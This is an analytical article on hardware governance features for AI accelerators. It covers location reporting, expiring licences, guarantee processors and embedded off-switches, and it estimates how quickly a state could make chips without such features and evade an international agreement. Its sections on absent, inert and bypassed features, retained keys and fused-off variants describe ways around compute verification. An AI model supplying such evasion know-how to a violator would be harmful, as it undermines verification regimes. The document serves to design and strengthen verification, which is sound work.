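# Making AI chips without governance features instead of defeating the features on deployed chips

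## Governance features, chip manufacture and breakout time

A governance feature is a function, built into an AI chip or its enclosure, that reports, verifies or limits how the chip is used. These chips are accelerators, which specialise in the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Analysts often count computing power in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, an accelerator released in 2022. Large AI models need many thousands of accelerators, so policy researchers have proposed that states could verify limits on AI through the chips.

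A state that had accepted such limits could cheat by defeating the features on chips it already owns, for example by opening an enclosure or extracting a secret key. It could also make new chips without working features. Better tamper resistance only makes the first method harder. To make new chips, the state would need factories, designers, memory suppliers and time.

### Three features and how far each has got

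Location reporting is the feature closest to everyday use. In its simplest form, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the reply came from at most 150 km away (about 100 km if the signal travelled through optical fibre). An operator can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but would need a stolen key to make it seem nearer.

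Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It relies on confidential computing, a set of hardware functions that encrypt data in use and let a chip prove its identity. Nvidia now calls the product Fleet Intelligence and lists it as generally available. By Nvidia's description, a small program on the customer's server streams data to Nvidia's cloud, and a remote service cryptographically checks each chip's integrity. The software only reports data and cannot switch anything off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to install it.

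That objection is now somewhat weaker. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to get official partner status. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia went further on 30 November and will make the tool mandatory for companies outside the United States that rent out accelerator capacity ("neoclouds"). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls, uses the records in its audits. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of the millions it has sold.

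An operating licence is a stronger measure, but so far only a proposal for AI accelerators. The chip, or a processor beside it, checks for a signed permission and stops working once that permission expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower variant that requires a valid licence only for computations above a certain size. It also suggests that a chip could stop working unless it receives a firmware update at regular intervals, for instance every three months. Nvidia opposes such measures. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. An expiring licence does let someone other than the owner decide whether the chip runs,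 although it is not a secret backdoor.

The most ambitious proposal is the guarantee processor, the centre of the design by Petrie and colleagues. This separate, general-purpose processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through it, so it can sign claims about the work done. Many such processors can combine their claims into one statement, for example that training a model took less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. If someone interferes with the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secret keys. Owners could also configure it to blow microscopic fuses and ruin the accelerator. The tamper-detection system is self-contained so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

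Much of this design is meant to build trust between rivals. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. Petrie and colleagues would make the whole design open source so that every party can audit it. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but list several unsolved technical problems and expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

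### What the law requires

No public international agreement in force requires governance features in AI chips. The closest thing to a legal requirement is a US export rule that had not become law by early December 2026.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require exporters to build security mechanisms into the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The office expects the Bureau of Industry and Security to need about ten more staff to run the scheme, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to put the act into the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's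 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June version of the act, shows how modest the requirement could be. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a mechanism to verify whether advanced AI chips sent to or moved within foreign countries have gone to a forbidden destination. A timed exchange with a trusted server would qualify, as would a periodic inventory at the customer's site, which requires no feature in the chip. The text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing or any location mechanism that involves physical changes to hardware. It exempts companies that only fabricate chips and does not cover chips inside the United States.

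Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary may waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have not dealt with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the rule. Enough foreign chips made without the features could therefore be grounds for dropping the requirement on covered chips.

An agreement between states would face the same difficulty, because a feature governs only the chips that contain it. Suppose a state owns 100,000 accelerators with perfect guarantee processors and another 20,000 that it built without them. The 100,000 would report accurately and pass every inspection while the state trained any model it liked on the 20,000. Better enclosures would not prevent this. Petrie and colleagues say that all parties would need to monitor the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors. Such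 monitoring can show that the governed chips are genuine, but it cannot by itself show that no other chips exist. For that, the parties have to know who can make an accelerator and how.

### From design to server

The H100 is a convenient chip to follow, because its production is typical and different companies control different steps.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip. Its engineers describe the circuit in code and use specialised software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to turn the code into a physical layout of about 80 billion transistors. Any governance feature inside the silicon, such as a security processor or a store for secret keys, has to be added at this stage. Nvidia also writes the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip's internal processors, and signs it so that the chip will reject firmware from anyone else. At tape-out, Nvidia releases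 the finished layout for mask making, and any later change to the circuit requires new masks.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) now takes control of the silicon. The layout becomes a mask set, several dozen plates that each carry the pattern for all or part of a layer. TSMC's fab (chip factory) then builds the circuit on silicon wafers by repeating one cycle hundreds of times: coat the wafer, expose it to light through a mask, etch away or add material, clean, and measure. Each wafer is 300 mm across and holds a few dozen H100 dies, the individual pieces of patterned silicon. Other companies make the machines. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography tools, and American and Japanese firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply much of the rest. The Dutch, American and Japanese governments can therefore influence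 what a fab can do long before it receives a design.

Next, fine probes test each die on the wafer electrically. Very few dies this large are flawless, so the server version of the H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processor blocks on its die, and the manufacturer permanently disables the rest. Manufacturers can also use one-time fuses to store settings and identity keys, and whoever writes the keys controls which chips can later be authenticated. Either the fab or a contract test company does this work, using test programs that the designer supplies.

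The die still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. An 80 GB H100 uses five working stacks. TSMC mounts the die and the stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of either HBM or packaging capacity can leave a manufacturer with finished dies that it cannot sell.

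Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the packaged chips into boards and servers. An enclosure with a guarantee processor would be added to the accelerator at about this stage. Fleet Intelligence depends on a program that an operator installs only at the last stage, in the customer's data centre.

Nvidia could leave a governance feature out of its design, but it relies on other companies to fabricate its chips. TSMC could alter the silicon but cannot sign Nvidia's firmware, and neither company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Several companies would therefore have to cooperate with a violation or fail to notice it, and other parties could look for one in several places. This protection weakens as more of the supply chain comes under one government. No country yet has every step of leading-edge production, including the manufacture of chipmaking equipment.

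### Levels of fabrication

States differ most in the wafer step. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, with a size such as 7 nm or 28 nm. A smaller size means that more transistors fit in the same area and each calculation uses less energy, although the sizes no longer measure any particular part of the transistor.

The main divide is in lithography. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with 193 nm light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. At about the 7 nm node, a fab without EUV can still print the finest layers, but it has to split each pattern over several exposures. Each added step can introduce errors.

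| Level | Technology | Example states |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge | 5 nm-class nodes or better, normally with EUV | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Equipment-limited | About 7 nm-class nodes with DUV, because EUV machines are unavailable | China |
| Trailing-edge | 14 nm and above | Germany, Singapore, Russia |
| No fabrication | No commercial production of logic chips | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |

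The table sorts states by the facilities on their territory, which they may not fully control. TSMC's plant in Arizona, for instance, is under American jurisdiction but relies on a Taiwanese company's engineers and know-how. Japan is also hard to classify, since most of its logic production is at older nodes while Rapidus, a company with heavy government backing, is trying to bring a 2 nm line into production.

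China's position could also change. Export controls keep EUV machines out of the country, but it still buys DUV equipment. According to Eastland, ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act, which lawmakers have agreed to attach to the same defence bill, would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. It would also require foreign suppliers to get American permission before servicing restricted machines already installed there.

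### Breakout time and detection time

Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to violate an agreement until it has enough ungoverned compute to matter. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year.

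For chips, breakout time has two parts. Lead time passes before the first usable chip appears: the state prepares a design, makes masks, processes wafers, and tests and packages the result. Then output has to accumulate. With steady production,

breakout time = lead time + (compute needed ÷ compute produced per month).

The amount of compute needed for breakout depends on what the agreement forbids and how much compute the other parties have. It has no natural value, unlike the mass of a bomb core. A few thousand H100-equivalents might be enough to break a strict cap on training but make no difference to the balance between two large powers.

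Detection time runs from the start of the violation until other parties recognise it with enough confidence to act. That clock can start later than the one for breakout. A state may decide to cheat and then spend months on things that the agreement permits, such as enlarging a declared fab or training engineers. Those months count towards breakout, but there is no violation yet for anyone to detect. The time left for a response is therefore

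warning time = breakout time − (legal preparation + detection time).

In a hypothetical case, a state needs ten months to make its first chip and then makes 5,000 H100-equivalents a month towards a goal of 30,000, so breakout takes 16 months. The violation begins after five months, because the work is legal until then. Other states have seven months left before breakout if they recognise the violation four months after it begins, but only one month if they need ten.

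One month is very little time, because detection only starts the response. Governments have to share evidence, hear the accused state's explanation, agree on what to do and then do it, and a measure such as cutting off HBM or spare parts takes time to have an effect. When detection time is much shorter than breakout time, they can do all of this before the violator has gained anything useful. A state that expects to be caught that early has less reason to try. The other parties benefit even if nobody cheats, because they do not need to keep a secret reserve of ungoverned chips in case someone else does.

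Inspectors have to weigh the speed of detection against their confidence that a violation has occurred. If they raise the alarm at the first odd shipment, they will detect violations quickly but make many false accusations, and governments may stop listening to them. A long breakout time gives inspectors more time to investigate ambiguous signs before anyone has to act. An agreement can lengthen breakout time by restricting equipment, memory or spare fab capacity, and shorten detection time through inspections and supply chain monitoring.

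## Absent, inert and bypassed governance features

A chip can leave the factory without an effective governance feature in three ways. The feature is **absent** if the finished unit contains no hardware that could perform it. New firmware or keys cannot fix this, so someone would have to add a component or make a different chip. The feature is **inert** if the hardware is present but does not work as shipped. The maker may have switched it off with a fuse, supplied firmware that never starts it, or left out the keys it needs. The feature is **bypassed** if it passes every functional test but the maker has kept a way to use the chip outside the agreed rules without the feature preventing or recording it.

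An inspector can look for a missing component or a failed response. A bypass is much harder to rule out, because the inspector has to show that no hidden route exists, and a chip that gives many correct responses may still accept an undisclosed key.

The definitions describe the chip and do not determine whether anyone has broken an agreement. For example, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says an agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics chips. A gaming card with no governance features would then be legal.

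### Who can cause each case

| Party | Absent | Inert | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Leaves the circuit out | Disables it in firmware | Builds in a hidden exception |
| Fab | Only with altered masks | Only if it also sets fuses or installs keys | With altered masks, or by copying keys it installs |
| Packager or server maker | Leaves off a separate guarantee processor | Does not connect or activate it | Adds a data path around it |
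| Key holder | Cannot | Withholds the keys | Issues keys or licences for forbidden use |

The designer has the most options because it controls the circuit and usually the firmware. To remove a feature without the designer's help, a fab would have to alter a circuit of tens of billions of transistors that it did not design, and the designer's tests might reveal the change. A fab that also sets the fuses and installs the identity keys has easier options. A key holder cannot change the hardware but may be able to bypass the feature without doing so.

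A state bound by an agreement may also help create the governance feature that enforces it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that such a state could introduce subtle weaknesses during design or manufacture, particularly in complex components that cannot be formally verified.

### What an inspector would see

A chip that lacks the governance feature should fail any competent inspection. If the feature is a separate processor, the inspector will find a component missing. If it belongs inside the accelerator die, the chip will not respond to a challenge and its layout will differ from the approved design. A state that makes such chips therefore has to keep them away from inspectors.

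An inert feature can pass a visual check because the silicon may match the approved design. It fails when the inspector sends the chip a challenge and gets no valid reply. A faulty part or outdated firmware could also cause this, so one failure is weak evidence that the maker deliberately left the feature inert. The inspector also has to test the units actually in use, because makers can set fuses and install keys chip by chip, and a working sample doesn't guarantee that the feature works on other units.

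A bypassed feature can pass both checks, and the chip can be in a declared data centre. If someone altered the chip after the parties approved its design, a physical comparison with that design could reveal the change. But if the weakness was already in the approved design, the chip would match it and the comparison would not expose the weakness.

People have suspected weaknesses of this second kind in cryptography. Aarne and Petrie mention two American standards, the cipher DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, in which the National Security Agency was suspected of planting weaknesses. Experts had the complete design of DES for well over a decade before they could tell that its disputed tables resisted an attack that was not public when the standard appeared.

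Aarne and Petrie propose that engineers from rival states design the feature together and justify every choice, so that unexplained choices stand out. If the states cannot work together, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. If one bloc then tried to use a backdoor in its own processor, the other bloc's processor would interfere. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the processors.

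### Separate and built-in features

The architecture determines which companies could leave a feature out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, preferred putting the feature on a separate processor rather than inside the accelerator. Outsiders can audit a small open-source chip more easily than part of a proprietary accelerator, and the same processor can serve several types of accelerator. However, anyone who obtains accelerators before they are assembled with the processor has unrestricted chips.

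Cryptographic pairing would reduce that risk, since the accelerator would not run without its particular guarantee processor. This would stop a thief or a dishonest packager, but not the designer, who can also leave the circuit that enforces the pairing out of the accelerator.

A governance feature is harder to separate from the accelerator when both are on the same die. Petrie and Aarne point out that the guarantee processor would then be on the same mask as the accelerator, so nobody could divert dies before the processor was added. Every die made from the approved mask set would have the feature, so a maker that wanted dies without it would need different masks, which inspectors could ask about.

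A governance feature that runs as firmware on a chip's existing processors needs no dedicated hardware. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control processors on each of its accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that some of them could run governance functions. If the firmware is missing, the feature is inert rather than absent, and the parties could fix the chip without replacing it, though they would normally need the designer to sign the new firmware. Auditors would also find it hard to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip.

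Ordinary software gives the weakest assurance because an operator can run something else, even if the chip can prove which software it ran on other occasions.

### The embedded off-switch

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) takes the built-in approach furthest. It proposes a chip with thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data from one area to another.

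Every block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops permitting operations. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the next request will contain a different number.

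The design relies on permission expiring because an "off" signal would be easy to block. Someone holding a stolen or hidden chip could shield it from radio signals and keep it off the internet.

Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the total on an H100. Most of these transistors would be used to check signatures.

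The large number of blocks defends against physical attack. To unlock a finished chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the operations they control, and then repeat the work on each additional chip. Petrie is mainly concerned with a well-funded group without state backing that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He also considers a state that has physical access to the chips and may have helped to make them.

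To remove the blocks, a designer that had already included them would have to replace every controlled operation with an ordinary version, lay out the chip again, test the design and order new masks. This would take time and change more of the design than leaving off a separate processor. But the designer would only have to do it once, because every chip made from the new masks would lack the blocks.

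Thousands of copies also give little protection against a flaw in the block's design, since every copy would contain it. Petrie suggests mixing several types of block, including some that use no random number generator and some that use no cryptography. This would help most if different parties designed and checked the different types, because a single company supplying them all could put an exception in each.

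The blocks use a public key to recognise a valid licence. Petrie would build this key permanently into the circuit, which would make a manufacturer's work easier to check. If the key were instead written into fuses after manufacture, someone could write a different one. With a built-in key, the masks determine whose licences the chip will accept, so changing the authoriser would require new masks.

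Petrie proposes addressing a compromised supply chain by auditing the final design and by taking apart and imaging a sample of chips. These checks must come from outside the chip, and they require access to the factory's output, which a state making chips in secret would not give.

### Tampering with a deployed chip

An attacker who tampers with a chip starts with one that was compliant when it left the factory. The attacker has to defeat defences that someone else built, usually one chip at a time, and inspectors may already have a record of the chip and where it should be. A manufacturer can avoid those defences with a single design decision that applies to every unit.

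Aarne and Petrie divide these cases somewhat differently. They put chips made secretly without the mechanism in the same group as stockpiles of legal chips that never had it, and they count a compromised manufacturing process as a form of tampering. Their division helps in deciding where to look, because a state has to hide the chips themselves if they lack the feature, but only the flaw if the feature has been bypassed. One compromised chip may be enough to copy a powerful model out of a governed system, but breaking the rules on training would take a large number of them.

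A signed firmware update is a borderline case. Suppose a government orders a designer to issue an update that switches off the feature on chips already in use. The chips were compliant when sold, but the feature is now inert. Nobody has opened an enclosure or stolen a key, and the designer has used a power it held from the start. It makes more sense to treat this as the maker's violation than as tampering, because a stronger enclosure would not have prevented it.

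Under the 2024 proposal by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, the guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it. An update could change the list of parties or the number of signatures required, so inspectors would need to check the current update rules as well as those installed at the factory.

A state willing to break an agreement openly does not need to defeat a feature that only reports, because it can stop sending the reports. If the feature can stop the chip, the state would still gain from having ungoverned chips after the break.

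### Hard cases

Chipmakers routinely sell one die in several versions. Nvidia enables 132 processor blocks in the server version of the H100 but only 114 in a plug-in card version. A maker could use the same method to sell an export version with a governance feature and a domestic version with the feature fused off. Under the definition used here, the domestic version's feature is inert even if the fuse is permanent, because the circuit is still on the die. An image of the silicon might not distinguish the two versions. Inspectors would have to test both and compare the number of working dies with the number of governed chips sold.

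A governance feature can be a performance limit set at the factory. Petrie and Aarne mention the H800, which Chinese companies bought when export controls prevented them from buying the H100. It has about half the H100's bandwidth over NVLink, the connection between nearby accelerators. If an agreement relied on a limit like that, a chip shipped with the limit switched off would have an inert governance feature, even if it looked normal. The limit would also have to be tight enough to matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days despite the reduced bandwidth.

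If a chip was designed before the agreement and is still in production, the feature is absent unless firmware can supply it. Whether making the chip is a violation depends on which date the parties choose. If they exempt every design that existed when they signed, a state can legally keep using its old masks to make as many chips without the feature as it likes. A cut-off based on the date of manufacture would prevent this, but inspectors would have to establish when each chip was made.

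Old designs can remain useful for some time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that an accelerator generation loses its value for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, followed by registration and, where possible, retrofitting. They do not expect the census to find every chip, since a government could press companies to falsify their records.

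A domestic accelerator that never had the feature, such as one of Huawei's current chips, has no approved version to compare it with, so a conformance check means nothing until the parties agree on one. They could require a new version of the chip or retrofit a guarantee processor, perhaps in the network card that connects the accelerator to others. Petrie and Aarne favor the network card partly because the processor could treat the accelerator as a black box, so the accelerator's designer would not have to reveal much. But the owner could detach a retrofitted processor more easily than a built-in one. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism can stop a country with its own chip production from making ungoverned chips.

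The last case is a chip that matches the approved design exactly but has keys issued by the violating state. Its governance feature is bypassed if the state can use those keys to evade the rules. A chip signs its reports with an identity key, so a state that kept a copy could sign false reports on other hardware. An authorisation key approves licences or firmware, and a state with sole control of one could give itself permission to do whatever the agreement forbids.

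Inspectors therefore have to verify how the keys were created and who controls them. Identity keys are safest if each chip generates its own and never releases the private half. The manufacturer normally supplies the list of matching public keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own list, so that outsiders can check for differences. For authorisation keys, Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if a key is stolen.

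Records of licences are less conclusive. A signed licence proves that someone issued it, but Petrie and colleagues note that it is technically harder to verify that a particular type of licence has not been issued. If only one state holds the key, the others may be unable to tell how many licences it has signed.

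## How long it takes to make enough chips without the feature

If production is steady, a state's breakout time can be written as

T = L + N ÷ (q × r)

where L is the lead time in months, N is the number of H100-equivalents the state needs, q is the number of H100-equivalents each chip provides, and r is the number of finished chips per month. The scarcest of logic dies, HBM and packaging capacity sets r. A state with dies for 50,000 accelerators a month but memory for only 10,000 can finish 10,000.

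Weak chips make the second term longer. Nvidia's H20, slowed down to comply with US export limits, does 16-bit arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed. Its q is about 0.15, so a state would need nearly seven H20s for each H100-equivalent.

### How many chips a violation takes

Treaty proposals often limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its 16-bit peak, but it spends part of any training run waiting for data. If it averages 40 per cent of its peak, it contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over a 90-day run. Dividing a treaty's training limit by that figure gives N, the number of H100s needed to reach the limit in one such run.

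The DeepSeek V3 training run offers a rough check on these assumptions. H800s calculate as fast as H100s, so on the same assumptions 2,048 of them would do 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and their draft treaty sets very low limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the treaty's thresholds beside those of three other proposals: *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

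| Training compute (FLOP) | What begins at this level | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 3 |
| 10²³ | Their ban on further training of existing models | 32 |
| 10²⁴ | Their ban on training new models | 320 |
| 10²⁵ | The ban in Al Ramiah and colleagues; licensing in Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ | The ban in Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre | 320,000 |

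The compute limits in the bans on training new models differ by a factor of a thousand, so a state might need only one small delivery of chips to violate one treaty but years to get enough to violate another. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Some existing models already exceed it, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About 1,600 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days.

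Some proposals also cap processing speed. Miotti and colleagues would set the limit at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would set it at 10²⁰, the peak speed of about 100,000. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

All these counts are rough. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve them, but they cover only one successful run, and a developer normally needs many experiments first and may have to restart a run that goes wrong. A state trying to catch up with the most advanced developers might need several times as many chips as the table lists. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, so the counts should fall over the longer term, and treaties would have to lower their limits to match.

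### From the decision to the first chip

Processing a wafer takes months, even for a customer with unlimited money. According to ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, making a chip takes about 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on how complex the process is. Final assembly and test can add four to eight weeks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that an accelerator ships about ten weeks after its wafer leaves the fab, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. If processing the wafer takes 12 to 16 weeks, the first chips will be ready five to six months after the fab starts work.

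Making new masks adds some time at the start. Companies rarely publish how long a full set takes, but four to six weeks is a reasonable assumption. This fits with Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, which reported that a tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months unless the customer pays extra for speed. A fab can speed up a few wafers by processing them first at each machine. This would help a state that needs only one batch, but a fab cannot give every wafer priority.

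Engineers then have to power on the first samples, look for faults and adjust the firmware until the chip runs at its planned speed. The chip also needs compilers, mathematical libraries and networking software before anyone can train a large model on it. How much of this work the state has to do depends on what it already has.

| Step | Old masks without the feature | Revised current design | New accelerator |
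|---|---|---|---|
| Design | None | 1–3 months (assumption) | 9–36 months |
| Masks, wafers and packaging | 5–6 months (no new masks) | 6–7 months | 6–7 months |
| Bring-up and software | Almost none | 1–3 months (assumption) | 3 months or more |
| Lead time | 5–6 months, or about 9 if the fab has reassigned the line | 8–13 months | 18–46 months or more |

**Old masks.** Reusing a mask set that predates the feature is the quickest of the three, because the design and its software already work. A realistic upper estimate is nine months, based on Nvidia's experience with the H20. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would license them again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025).

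Part of the delay was commercial. Nvidia had released its reserved production slots at TSMC, and an earlier TrendForce article (2025) relayed a report that TSMC had already given them to other products. A government that controlled the fab could order it to make these chips first, which would bring the lead time closer to the five or six months that production takes.

A mask set can still be used after a pause in production. Nvidia stopped making the H200, another chip of the H100's generation, in 2025. Reuters reported that by 17 March 2026 Nvidia had been restarting production for several weeks, after receiving export licences and new orders. *Nvidia says restarting production of China-bound chips* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes Huang as saying, "Our supply chain is getting fired up." Neither report gives a date for the first new chips.

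Chips already in a warehouse have no lead time. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. That is more than twice the 320,000 accelerators needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP run.

Many old mask sets would still be usable when an agreement began. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect new chips with better security to take at least two years to develop, including time for rival states to become confident that nobody has planted a backdoor. A separate guarantee processor might take one to two years to develop, plus another year to mass-produce and retrofit. Fabs would presumably keep making existing designs in the meantime. Destroying the old masks afterwards would delay a violator by only a few weeks if it had kept the layout files and could still make masks.

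If the only masks available include the feature, the state has to change the design. A small change can be quick. In August 2024, Nvidia said it had changed a mask for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, to improve yield. It planned to start ramping up production in its fourth fiscal quarter, Fierce Sensors reported. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, later called the change successful, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q3, sees Hopper, Blackwell shipping in Q4*. Nvidia reported billions of dollars in Blackwell sales for that quarter, which ended in January 2025, five months after the announcement.

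Nvidia had already tested Blackwell when it made this change. A state could move about as fast if it could disable the feature by cutting a few wires, because it would need only a few new masks and the fab could use partly processed wafers. Removing the embedded security blocks that Petrie proposes would take longer because it requires a new layout.

A state willing to leave the feature inactive may not have to change the masks. It could start with chips already being made at the factory, and the first could be ready within weeks.

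Developing a new accelerator from scratch takes years. Tom's Hardware gives 18 months to two years as the usual time to design a custom chip. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for a high-performance chip at a leading-edge node. Delivery can take many more months after tape-out, even for an experienced company. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that Nvidia taped out Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in October 2025 and was just starting to ship systems in late August 2026.

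The first version may also fail. The designers then have to find the fault, correct the layout and repeat tape-out, which could add six months or more. This risk is lower if the state revises a proven design, and almost zero if it reuses old masks.

### Whether AI tools shorten chip design

The best recent evidence comes from Jalapeño, an accelerator that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. It is meant for running trained models rather than training them. OpenAI (2026) said the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out and that its own models sped up parts of it. OpenAI believes this was the fastest development of any comparable chip.

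Shan and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the same project at about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. Because it includes hiring, this figure is the better guide for a state without a design team, though it is still shorter than the usual two to three years.

It is hard to tell how much of the time saved was due to AI. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, which also shortens the work. Shan and colleagues credit heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team as well. OpenAI said that AI assistance reduced the area of two important parts of the chip by 8 and 10 per cent, but that measures the quality of the design, not how long it took. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar team working without AI.

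The evidence on software is more direct. Shan and colleagues report that Codex, OpenAI's coding system, wrote efficient low-level programs for running a DeepSeek model on Jalapeño without help from the engineers who normally write them. In some settings the chip's throughput more than doubled in under two weeks. OpenAI supplied the performance figures, but Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory. Lack of software has held back many accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, so a state with a new design could gain a lot from this kind of help.

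AI has done much less to speed up the factory stages. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, and by late August 2026 its engineers had spent three months with working chips. The first chips therefore took about six months to arrive, as is usual. Production is due to increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output late in the year. If AI halved an 18-month design phase, the state would save nine months but still need about nine more for manufacture and bring-up. If the state reused old masks, AI would save it almost no time.

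### From wafers to accelerators

Output depends first on how many dies fit on a wafer. A standard approximation is

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the dies that the curved edge cuts off. An H100 die measures 814 mm², so a 300 mm wafer holds about 63. If the outer 3 mm is unusable, as Epoch AI assumes, it holds about 60.

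Some of those dies will not work, and some working dies will be lost in packaging. Suppose that 60 per cent of the dies are good and 90 per cent of packages succeed:

63 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 34 accelerators per wafer.

Fabs usually move wafers in lots of 25, so one lot would give about 850 accelerators, and 10,000 wafers a month would give about 340,000 a month.

Epoch AI's figures allow a check on the assumed yields. Epoch puts die yields at 50 to 85 per cent for leading-edge nodes, and packaging yields at 95 to 99 per cent for the method used on the H100. With 63 dies on each wafer, that gives 30 to 53 accelerators per wafer. The true figure may be in the lower part of that range because larger dies have lower yields and the H100's is very large, although Nvidia salvages many imperfect dies by disabling faulty blocks. Thirty-four is a reasonable working number for an experienced manufacturer,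 but a new one could do much worse.

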